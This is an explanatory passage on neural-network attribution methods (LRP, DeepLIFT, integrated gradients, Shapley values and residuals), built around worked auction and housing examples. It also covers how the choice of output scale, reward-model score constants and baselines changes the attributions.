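Ancona and colleagues show that gradient times input, DeepLIFT with Rescale and basic LRP all multiply weights along routes and differ only in the number they use at each nonlinearity. Gradient times input uses the slope, DeepLIFT uses the multiplier m, and LRP uses the ratio of output to input, y/z. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, so basic LRP is the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network. But a sigmoid returns about 0.5 when its input is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP fails to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids.

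Because basic LRP is often noisy in deep networks, many users switch to a rule that favours positive weights:

zⱼₖ = aⱼ × (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺)

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Setting γ = 0 restores the basic rule. Letzgus and colleagues report that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, brings the results closer to Shapley values. In their tests on two-layer networks they used 2.5 for the lower layer and 0 for the upper.

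We can apply these settings to the auction network from the first section:

price = ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The upper layer gives the three neurons relevances of 1,000, 100 and 0. Both bids enter the first neuron with a weight of 1, so its 1,000 splits into 550 and 450 for any γ. Only the split of the second neuron's 100 depends on γ:

| γ in the lower layer | Second neuron's 100 splits into | Total for the bid of 1,100 | Total for the bid of 900 |
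|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 and −450 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 130.5 and −30.5 | 680.5 | 419.5 |
| Very large | 100 and 0 | 650 | 450 |

With γ = 2.5, for example, the bids contribute 3.5 × 1,100 = 3,850 and −900, for a sum of 2,950, so the first bidder gets 3,850/2,950 of the 100. As γ grows, the totals approach the Shapley values.

DeepLIFT and LRP both have problems with networks that multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) to show that DeepLIFT can lose completeness. At the input (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, their formula for DeepLIFT gives each feature a contribution of 1, so the contributions sum to 2 although the output is 1. IG gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to the output.

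Transformers, and therefore most reward models, multiply activations together in every attention layer. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that attention and layer normalisation (a step that rescales activations) both break LRP's conservation of relevance. A common fix is to treat the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. The contributions then omit any effect the input had by changing where the network attends. AttnLRP, a variant for transformers, is meant to include that effect.

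### Why complete methods disagree

The table shows the results for the auction, with baselines of zero where the method needs one:

| Method | Cost | Bid of 1,100 | Bid of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 backward pass | 1,100 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20–300 backward passes | 1,100 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 backward pass | 1,100 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1 backward pass | 650 | 450 |
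| LRP, γ = 0 | 1 backward pass | 1,100 | 0 |
| LRP, γ = 2.5 in the lower layer | 1 backward pass | 681 | 419 |
| Shapley value | up to 2^d sets of features | 650 | 450 |

Every row adds up to 1,100, but the second bidder's share is either zero or about 40% of the price. We can't tell which is right by checking for completeness.

IG and the Shapley value disagree partly because they use different paths. IG raises both bids together, while the Shapley value averages the two paths that raise one bid at a time. One of these paths gives attributions of 1,100 and 0, and the other gives 200 and 900. Any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution, by the same proof as for the straight line.

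Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not decide between Shapley values and IG, because it applies only to rules that use the outputs with each feature either present or absent, which for the auction are 0, 1,100, 900 and 1,100. IG also uses the gradients at the bids in between. It satisfies versions of the same four axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike. Economists already knew the method as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing.

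Researchers have proposed many other paths, mostly for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists paths that start from a blurred image, avoid regions with noisy gradients, or keep every intermediate point close to real data. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) gradually reveals information about the features and tracks the network's expected output. Its attributions are also complete.

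Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on the smaller of two numbers, and think it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Sarpong and Commey similarly say that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But the methods also measure different things, and users can choose which they want to know. IG's zero for the second bidder is right if we want to know whose bid moved the price as both grew. It is a poor guide for a seller deciding whom to invite next time, since the second bidder alone would have paid 900. IG's attribution is also unstable. If the second bidder had offered 1,101, the price would have risen by 1 and all of IG's credit would have moved to that bidder, while the Shapley values would have been 550 and 551.

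The propagation rule is another source. Bach and colleagues warned from the start that a split that conserves relevance is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. One of their examples divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, so every feature gets the same sign as the output. For the house worth 260 in the first section, this rule would change the contribution of age, measured from zero, from −30 to +27.

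*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) therefore treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that users should justify. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) tries to reduce this freedom by deriving relevance propagation from a mathematical principle. It shows that only one flow of relevance both conserves relevance and matches the flow of activations in the forward pass.

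Biases need a rule of their own. For the same house, the features' terms add up to 230, and the constant supplies the other 30:

| Treatment of the constant 30 | Area | Age | Garage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unassigned | 240 | −30 | 20 | 230 |
| Share it equally | 250 | −20 | 30 | 260 |
| Share it in proportion to the terms | 271 | −34 | 23 | 260 |

Bach and colleagues share the bias equally among the inputs in their linear example. LRP leaves the bias unassigned if the sum in the denominator includes it, and shares it proportionally if the sum does not. IG and DeepLIFT do not need to assign the bias, because a constant cancels when we subtract the baseline's output.

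### The same function in a different network

LRP can also give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. The auction price has at least three forms:

| Network | LRP, γ = 0 | LRP, γ = 2.5 in the lower layer |
|---|---|---|
| ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1,100 and 0 | 681 and 419 |
| ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1,100 and 0 | 261 and 839 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1,100 and 0 | 1,100 and 0 |

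In the second network, the neuron for x₂ has a relevance of 900 and the neuron for the difference has 200. With γ = 0, the second bidder gets +900 from the x₂ neuron and −900 from the difference neuron, which cancel. A positive γ shrinks the negative share to −61 but leaves the +900 unchanged. The attributions in the first network were therefore close to the Shapley values partly because of how we wrote the maximum.

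DeepLIFT has a similar weakness, even with the Rescale rule. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always return the same output:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both networks return 1. IG attributes 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. In the second network, the outer ReLU is inactive for the first half of the straight line from the baseline to (3, 1), but its input and output are both 0 at the start and 1 at the end. DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints, so it uses a multiplier of 1, as if the ReLU had been active throughout.

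Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw, since training runs that differ only in their random starting point can arrive at different weights for the same function. Letzgus and colleagues accept that LRP relies on the network's internal representation, and say that it works best when that representation is reasonably disentangled. This dependence can be informative for someone studying how the network computes its output. It is hard to defend when the attributions are used to divide a price among bidders, because nobody chose the form of the network for that purpose.

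### Causal Integrated Gradients

All the methods so far treat the features as separate inputs, but in reality one feature may cause another. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, extend IG to features with a known causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If pᵢ(α) is the value of feature i along the path, its contribution is

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂α dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ × ∂pⱼ/∂pᵢ × dpᵢ/dα dα

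The first term is the direct effect, which counts only the part of the feature's change that its own causes do not explain. The sum is the indirect effect through the features j that i influences. The graph changes how credit for each step is divided among the features. Michiels and colleagues describe this as routing the path along the graph, but the network still runs on points along the ordinary straight line.

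Suppose the first bidder in the auction watches the second and raises by one unit for every unit the second bids. The graph has an arrow from the second bid to the first. The method gives the second bidder 900 of the 1,100, because that part is a response to the second bid, and gives the first bidder the remaining 200. If the arrow points the other way, the method gives all 1,100 to the first bidder.

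Every dependency in the graph must have a direction, and the graph can't contain loops. The method also needs a model that predicts each feature from its causes. Michiels and colleagues train one on data and assume that the unexplained part of each feature is added to the prediction. Their proof of completeness holds for any graph, including a wrong one, so checking the sum won't reveal an arrow that points the wrong way.

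The method violates the dummy axiom by design. For f = 3x₂, suppose x₁ causes x₂, and x₂ rises by a for each unit of x₁. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the method attributes 3a to x₁, although the network never uses x₁. This is twice the conditional Shapley value of x₁ in the earlier example.

In simulations with up to 1,000 features, the method ranked the features at the top of the graph almost exactly by their true causal effects, but it was given the true causal mechanisms, which a real user would have to estimate. On real gene-expression data, it was better than ordinary IG at finding the regulators that drive a cell's response to interferon, but worse at finding the genes whose activity changed most.

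Removing or reversing arrows in the graph made the results worse, while adding false ones did little harm. A hidden common cause is harder to handle, because its influence is counted in the direct effects of the features it acts on.

The method runs in minutes, compared with hours for causal Shapley values, but is slower than ordinary IG. Michiels and colleagues describe it as true to the data rather than to the model, and do not recommend it for debugging a network. Ordinary IG suits debugging better because it assigns zero attribution to an input that the network ignores.

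## Choosing the number to explain and the value to compare it with

The methods in the last two sections explain a given output relative to a given baseline. We have to choose both, and these choices can matter more than the method. For example, a model that prices houses may compute the logarithm of the price before the price itself, and we could explain either number. We also need a baseline, such as a price of zero, the average price or the price of the house next door.

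### The scale of the output

Suppose a model starts from a base price of 100, multiplies it by 4 for a good location and by 0.5 for poor condition, and returns 200. The Shapley values depend on whether we explain the price or its natural logarithm:

| Output explained | Reference value | Location (× 4) | Condition (× 0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | +225 | −125 | +100 |
| Log of price | 4.605 | +1.386 | −0.693 | +0.693 |

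The features interact on the price scale but not on the log scale, where multiplication becomes addition. A good location adds 300 to the price of a house in normal condition but only 150 to that of a house in poor condition, for an average of 225. Poor condition lowers the price by 50 in an ordinary location and by 200 in a good one.

Log contributions convert into factors, since e^1.386 = 4, but not into amounts of money. Dividing the 100 in proportion to them would give +200 and −100, which add up to 100 but differ from the Shapley values of the price. Actuaries and epidemiologists often use models whose factors multiply, and "location quadruples the price" may be all they want to know. An owner deciding whether to pay for repairs needs an amount of money, even though that amount depends on the location.

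Developers often transform the targets to make training easier. Letzgus and colleagues recommend converting the output back to its original unit before explaining it. If the developers only subtracted the mean price and divided by the standard deviation, the conversion multiplies every contribution by that standard deviation. If they took logarithms, the exponential function must be included in the network being explained, and the contributions change as shown in the table.

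A change of scale can even reverse a contribution's sign. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study models that add up features into a score, convert the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. A bank might use the probability to estimate how many loans will fail and the decision to accept or reject applicants. With their formulas we can work out an example. Let the score be 1 + x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and normally distributed with means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The probability is the standard normal curve evaluated at the score, and the bank accepts anyone whose score is at least 0. For an applicant with x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 0, the Shapley values are:

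| Output explained | Reference value | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probability | 0.658 | +0.086 | +0.044 | 0.788 |
| Decision (1 = accept) | 0.673 | +0.212 | +0.115 | 1 |

The value of x₁ is slightly below average, so it lowers the score, but it adds almost 9 percentage points to the probability. This happens because the curve flattens towards the top, so a score far below average lowers the probability much more than a score equally far above average raises it. Knowing that x₁ is close to its average makes very low scores unlikely, which raises the expected probability. Kumar and Chandran also find cases where the most important feature changes with the scale, and conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. When two methods disagree about a prediction, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both explain the same output.

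### Several outputs reduced to one

Attribution methods require a single number, so when a network returns several, people often add them up or average them. Suppose a network forecasts a household's electricity use for each hour of the day, and a timer on the car charger moves 5 kilowatt-hours from the evening to the night. The timer contributes −5 to the evening and +5 to the night, but 0 to the daily total. Opposite effects cancel like this under any method that satisfies the linearity axiom. Averaging has the same problem and also dilutes effects that occur in only one hour. Adding up the absolute values of the hourly attributions would give 10 kilowatt-hours, but the result would have no sign and would no longer satisfy completeness.

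A total is the right number to explain if the question is about the total, such as a household's daily bill or a molecule's energy, which some networks compute as a sum over atoms. It is a poor choice if the values are summed only to get a single number.

The coordinates of an angle are an example of the second case. A network that predicts the time of day or the direction of someone's gaze usually returns coordinates, and a fixed formula called a decoder turns them into an angle or direction. In the plane, the decoder reads the angle of the vector and ignores its length. Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, use the function e^b × (sin a, cos a), in which input a sets the angle and input b sets only the length:

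| Inputs (a, b) | Coordinates | Sum of coordinates | Decoded angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0°, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0° |
| (0°, 1) | (0, 2.72) | 2.72 | 0° |
| (90°, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 90° |

If we explain the sum of the coordinates, b gets a contribution of 1.72 for a change that doesn't affect the angle. When a changes the angle by 90 degrees, the sum stays the same, so there is no change to attribute.

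The solution is to explain the decoded angle, which means including the decoder when we compute gradients. IG then gives b a contribution of exactly zero, and the contributions add up to the change in the angle, provided that the software tracks the angle continuously. Otherwise, a move from 23:50 to 00:10 on a clock counts as almost 24 hours. Computing IG for the raw coordinates and correcting for the decoder at the end can wrongly give b a nonzero contribution, such as about −2.56 on the path from (0°, 0) to (90°, 1).

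Zaqy and Bent measured the size of this problem using images in which one half determines the direction of the output vector and the other half determines only its length. They used Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from an image network's gradients and activations. When they applied it to the raw coordinates, the half that determines only length received 50% of the attribution for an angle in the plane and 72% for a direction in space. After they removed the part of the gradient that affects only the length, that half received less than 0.1%. These networks processed the two halves in separate branches. The error shrank as the branches shared more internal features, so it may be smaller in ordinary networks.

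A direction in space poses a further difficulty because it can change in more ways than a single number can capture. Zaqy and Bent prove that every smooth scalar summary of a direction has points where it does not respond when the direction changes slightly. In a test on the orientation of objects in photographs, they deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest. The predicted orientation moved by an average of 48.9 degrees when the ranking came from the sum of the coordinates, 49.2 degrees when it came from a single number computed after decoding, and 63.0 degrees when it came from a method that kept all directions of change. Their results for predicting the time of day from plant images were mixed.

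### The arbitrary constant in reward scores

A reward model also returns a number with a part that its training ignores. Training on comparisons fixes the scores only up to a constant, as the first section explained. Since both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

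where x is the prompt, y is the answer and c is any function of the prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, c(x) cancels, so r and r′ have the same training loss and rank the answers identically.

This undermines attributions of a raw score to the words of a prompt. Suppose the word "urgent" in a prompt contributes +2. A second reward model could give the same scores, minus 2 whenever the prompt contains that word. It would fit the comparisons equally well, but the word's contribution would be 0.

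In practice the constants are not random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four answers each and used reward models to select the best 30% of all the answers. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant. This made the selection worse for all six of their main models, whereas removing meaningless constants should have improved it or left it unchanged. For the three models trained on comparisons, the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These three models' constants evidently carried some information about which prompts had good answers.

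On a second dataset, though, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings. An attribution of the raw score cannot separate the useful part of the constant from the rest.

Developers can fix the overall level of the scores during training by using regression on ratings of single answers, because the loss penalises any shift away from the ratings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps the comparisons between answers and adds labels for whether a single answer exceeds a fixed quality threshold.

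For an existing model trained on comparisons, it is safer to explain the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, like the gap of 6.734 in the first section. The constant cancels, and the gap has a unit because it is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first answer. A contribution of 0.69 to the gap doubles those odds. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) builds on such comparisons by altering the answers along attributes that people use to judge them, though the method can't always find a suitable alteration that reverses the preference. If there is only one answer, its score can be compared with the average score of other answers to the same prompt. That average depends on which language model writes them, so the explanation should name the model.

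### A reference value for the auction

Comparing two answers provides a reference value automatically, as does a classifier's decision boundary between "cat" and "not a cat". A price or a temperature has no such boundary, and Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user's question should determine the reference value. In their auction example, the seller won't accept less than 1,000, so they want to know why the price is 1,100 rather than 1,000.

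Subtracting 1,000 from the network's output achieves nothing by itself. Shapley values and gradients depend on differences between outputs, and these stay the same. We could instead adjust the finished contributions, and there are two simple ways to do so. Shifting subtracts an equal part of the 1,000 from each contribution, and scaling multiplies each contribution by 100/1,100:

| Method | Bid of 1,100 | Bid of 900 | Sum |
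|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values against zero | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Shifted | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| Scaled | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Shapley values of the clipped price | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Shifting blames the second bidder for lowering a price that this bidder did not lower, and scaling gives the same bidder 41 for an offer that the seller would have refused. The last row comes from changing the function before explaining it:

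g⁺(x) = max(0, price − 1,000)

With no bids, g⁺ is 0. The bid of 1,100 raises it to 100 whether it arrives first or second, and the bid of 900 never changes it.

Clipping requires the reference value to lie between zero and the output, because if the item sold for 950, g⁺ would be 0 and the shortfall of 50 would go unexplained. Clipping can also introduce some bias, though Letzgus and colleagues expect it to be small.

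The alternative is to keep the original function and choose a baseline input whose output is 1,000. Many inputs meet this condition, and they give different Shapley values. Starting from bids of 1,000 and 900, the values are 100 and 0. Starting from 900 and 1,000, they are 150 and −50, because part of the change in price now comes from the second bidder's lower offer. Averaging over many such baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them but takes more computation.

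### Retraining and restructuring

LRP doesn't use a baseline input, so neither approach works for it directly. Subtracting 1,000 from the constant in the network's last layer doesn't help, because LRP can leave constants unassigned and the other contributions would stay the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose two deeper changes to the network.

Retraining fits a new network to f(x) − ỹ, where ỹ is the reference value, using training cases whose targets lie in a chosen range. The last layer's bias has to stay frozen, or the network could absorb the −ỹ there. Retraining works for any architecture, but it requires suitable data and a separate run for each reference value. The new network may also reach similar predictions from different features, in which case the explanation no longer describes the original network.

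Restructuring rewrites the last layers without changing the function. It requires a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear layer. If the neurons have activations aⱼ and weights wⱼ, we look for reference activations ãⱼ whose weighted sum is ỹ:

y − ỹ = Σ wⱼ(aⱼ − ãⱼ) + b, where Σ wⱼãⱼ = ỹ

Many choices of ãⱼ satisfy this equation. Letzgus and colleagues use one they call flooding, ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t), with the level t chosen to satisfy the equation. Subtracting ãⱼ from aⱼ leaves the smaller of aⱼ and t. This reduces large activations, which tend to represent coarse effects, to t and leaves small ones unchanged.

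In the auction network, the neuron for the sum of the bids has an activation of 2,000, the neuron for their difference has 200, and the third neuron has 0. All weights are ½. Before flooding, the sum neuron contributes 1,000, which is the average bid, and the difference neuron contributes 100. Flooding with t = 100 leaves 100 for each of these two neurons, so each contributes 50.

The neurons now have constants subtracted from them, which LRP can't handle directly. Each one therefore becomes a combination of three ordinary ReLUs:

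ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(ã − z)

With γ = 2.5 in the lower layer and no biases in the propagation rule, the bidders get about 93 and 7. This is much closer to the clipped answer of 100 and 0 than the 62 and 38 we get by scaling the original LRP contributions. But restructuring, like LRP, also depends on how the network represents the function. If we write the price as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) instead, the same procedure gives about 65 and 35.

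Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches on five datasets with 4 to 13 features, including housing values in Boston and an auction with eight bidders. They trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on each dataset and measured the squared difference between the contributions and the Shapley values of the clipped function. The error was more than 22% lower with restructuring than with scaling, and 17% lower with retraining. In the auction, shifting had a larger error than random contributions with the right total. Restructuring still had 12% to 61% of the error of such random contributions, depending on the dataset and the reference value. Its advantage over scaling was greater in networks with only 20 neurons. In a large network, a coarse effect can be spread over many neurons with small activations, and flooding then incorrectly treats it as many fine effects.

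Two larger applications have no known right answer, but they show what a closer reference value can reveal. One is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For a 96-year-old, every part of the face contributed to the estimate when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did when it was 80. In a photograph of a baby in a hat, the hat mattered little compared with an age of 10, but compared with higher ages it seemed to make the baby look older. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may have mistaken the hat for white hair.

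The other application is a network that predicts the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into separate atoms. Chemists expect most of this energy to lie in the bonds, and more of it in double bonds than in single ones. With a reference value of zero, the atoms received so much of the energy that the bonds were hard to tell apart. Letzgus and colleagues then retrained the network with a reference based on the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. The double bond and the ring now stood out in a map of paracetamol.

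They also stretched one bond in another molecule by 0.4 ångström. The retrained network's map showed the change at that bond, while the original network's map hardly changed. The two networks were similarly accurate on normal molecules, but for this stretch the original predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the networks rather than the reference value.

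### Dividing the output into ranges

Retraining and restructuring have to start again for every new reference value. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, avoid this by cutting the output into ranges and explaining each one separately. They add a set of "range experts" after the output, each of which returns the part of the output that falls within its range. For ranges of width τ, expert m returns

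zₘ = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

The experts add up to y, so the prediction stays the same. With ranges of 500, the Shapley values for the auction are:

| Part of the price | Bid of 1,100 | Bid of 900 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Whole price | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |

The top range is the clipped function again. To explain why the price is above 500, we add the rows for the upper two ranges and get 400 and 200. For methods that satisfy linearity, any weighted sum of the experts can be explained the same way, so software can compute the rows once and answer new questions immediately. LRP needs extra work here too, because all the experts take the same single output as input, and a trained substitute has to separate them inside the network. Letzgus's (2024) thesis, *XAI for understanding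 deep neural networks in regression*, presents XpertAI as an extension of retraining and restructuring.

The experts can change the ranking of the features. In a network trained to predict the quality ratings of about 1,700 Spanish red wines, ordinary IG ranked price as by far the most important feature for the excellent ones. When the output was split into three ranges, price contributed a lot only in the lowest range and almost nothing in the range that separates good wines from excellent ones.

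In a second age-estimation network, the mouth area raised the estimate for old faces overall but lowered it in the range above 77 years. The XpertAI paper checked this by covering the mouth with one from an average, younger face. The estimated age rose in many of the photographs, consistent with the range expert's attribution.

The strongest evidence comes from a wind turbine test, because the true losses were known. The paper took real data from a 2-megawatt turbine and added artificial losses like those that occur when a turbine does not face the wind. Ordinary LRP overestimated the power lost to this fault because it included effects from outside the turbine's current operating range. The range experts came much closer to the true losses on average.

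Across five datasets, XpertAI improved results on a standard test of attributions by 2.5% to 51% for LRP and by 2% to 11% for IG. The gain for IG was probably smaller because its baseline was already the average input, which supplies some context. Users still have to decide where the ranges begin and end, and each range needs enough data.

### Choosing a baseline input

So far the user has named a reference value and the method has had to find a suitable comparison. It is often easier to start from a baseline input that means something and take whatever output the network gives for it. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, did this with a network that reads a map of the year's surface temperatures, with 10,512 points, and estimates the global mean temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases. The maps came from climate simulations.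 For a simulated map of 2022 the network returned 15.4°C, which they explained against four baselines:

| Baseline map | Its output | Sum of contributions | Regions that contribute most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55° south and 55° north, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern and northern Pacific Oceans |
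| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Oceans |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern and northern Pacific Oceans |

The Himalayas matter a great deal for the difference from the 19th century but not for the difference from 0°C. The attribution map for the difference from 0°C mostly shows that the tropics and subtropics are warm, which climate scientists already know. It also depends on how the network responds to an input map unlike any in its training data.

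The simulated 2025 map had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, so it differed sharply there from the map it was compared with, yet the region received little attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network had learned to ignore El Niño, as it should when estimating the effect of outside influences.

They computed every map with both IG and Deep SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values by working backwards through the network. With the same baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps, perhaps because the network was small and nearly linear. Anyone who compared IG against one baseline with Deep SHAP against another would have blamed the methods for a difference that came from the baselines. This mistake is easy to make with gradient times input and LRP, which normally assume a baseline of zero without the user specifying one.

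A close, realistic baseline usually gives a more specific explanation but leaves a smaller difference to explain. The network's average error on the test data was 0.068°C, which is small compared with 15.4°C but almost a quarter of the 0.3°C that separates 2022 from 2025. When a single baseline would be noisy or arbitrary, *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) recommends averaging over many baselines, as interventional Shapley values do. The attributions then explain why this case differs from a typical one.

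Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which IG attributions for most features had different signs with a baseline of zeros than with an average baseline. They consider such a difference a failure only if the researcher does not state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. They therefore include both the baseline and the exact output explained in their checklist for attribution studies.

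## What a sum of contributions leaves out

Contributions can add up exactly to a carefully chosen output and still hide how the features work together. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues compare the two models mentioned in the first section, whose features all have a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1):

f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

The features are independent with a mean of 0. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both f₁ and f₂ by 0.1, but raising x₂ by 0.1 raises f₁ by 0.1 and f₂ by 0.2. The contributions don't show this difference.

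Completeness guarantees a single total. A model with three features has eight values v(S), one for each set of known features, and three contributions can reproduce all eight only if the features' effects simply add up. For f₂ they don't:

| Known features | v(S) for f₂ | Sum of their Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 2 |
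| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 3 |

The sum is right for four sets and too high by 1 for the other four. For f₁, it is right for all eight. Game theorists call a game like f₁'s inessential because each player adds a fixed amount to any set it joins, so the players gain nothing by working together.

### Shapley residuals

A Shapley residual measures how far one feature is from adding the same amount to every set. The idea builds on Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game*, who place the values v(S) on the corners of a cube. Each edge joins two sets that differ by one feature. For x₂ in f₂, the calculation has four steps:

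1. On each of the four edges that add x₂, write the change in v. The changes are 0, 0, 2 and 2.
2. Write 0 on the other eight edges, because only the effect of x₂ is of interest.
3. Find new corner values, starting from 0 at the empty set, whose differences along all twelve edges come as close as possible to these numbers in squared error.
4. Subtract the new differences from the numbers on the edges. The remainder is the residual.

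An exact fit is impossible here. Differences between corner values would add up to the same total on both routes from the empty set to {x₂, x₃}, but the edge values add up to 0 if x₂ comes first and to 2 if x₃ comes first.

The closest corner values are 0.5 for x₂ alone, −0.5 for x₃ alone and 1 for both:

| Edge | Effect of x₂ | Closest fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x₂ to the empty set | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
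| Add x₂ to {x₃} | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Add x₃ to the empty set | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Add x₃ to {x₂} | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The same numbers appear on the opposite face of the cube, where x₁ is also known, and the four edges that add x₁ have a residual of 0. The new value at the corner with all the features is 1, which is the Shapley value of x₂. Stern and Tettenhorst prove that these two values are equal for every game.

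The residual has eight entries of ±0.5, so its size is √(8 × 0.25) = √2. The size of the original differences is √(2² + 2²) = √8. The normalised size is therefore √2/√8 = 0.5. The residual for x₁ is 0. The residual of a group is the sum of its members' residuals. This sum is also 0 for x₂ and x₃ together, so these two features interact only with each other.

With two features there is a shortcut. If a feature adds p when it comes first and q when it comes second, its normalised residual is |p − q| / (2√(p² + q²)). The largest possible value is about 0.71, when p and q are equal and opposite. Here are the results for the auction and for two of Kumar and colleagues' examples:

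| Example | Feature | Adds when first | Adds when second | Shapley value | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Bid of 1,100 | 1,100 | 200 | 650 | 0.40 |
| Auction | Bid of 900 | 900 | 0 | 450 | 0.50 |
| Admissions | Gender | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Office occupancy | Light | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.69 |

The invented admissions model computes g + d − 2gd and admits anyone who scores above 0. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. In department 1, a woman scores 0 and a man scores 2, so gender alone decides who gets in. Yet both of the woman's Shapley values are 0, because gender's separate effect cancels its effect in combination with the department.

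The occupancy example comes from real data, on which Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. For one light reading at 10 o'clock, the light raises the expected probability by 16 percentage points if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 24 if the hour is known. The average is close to zero, so a ranking by Shapley values would put light near the bottom. They also examined a model that predicts income from census data. The Shapley values for sex were near zero for both men and women, but the residuals were much larger for some women than for men, which suggests that the model combines sex with other features differently for those women.

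### What zero and large residuals mean

A residual of zero means that the feature adds the same amount to every set of other features at this input. If a model is additive in a feature, the feature's interventional residual is always zero. But a zero residual at one input doesn't prove that the model is additive in the feature, or guarantee anything about other inputs, even nearby ones. At (1, 1, 0), for example, x₂ and x₃ both have Shapley values and residuals of 0 in f₂, since the product is zero whether we know one of them or both. Raising x₃ from 0 to 1 would still raise the output by 2.

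A large interventional residual is a sign that the feature's contribution depends on what else is known. With conditional Shapley values, a large residual may come from the data instead of the network. In the second section's linear model, x₁ + 3x₂ with correlation a, both features have a conditional residual of size 2a, although the network has no interaction between them. Comparing the interventional and conditional residuals would help separate these causes.

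Like exact Shapley values, residuals require v(S) for every set. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, for which the vectors have between a million and a billion entries. They present the residual as a warning to accompany Shapley values, not as an explanation, and say that people may find it hard to interpret. In their paper, they do not test whether it helps anyone make better decisions.

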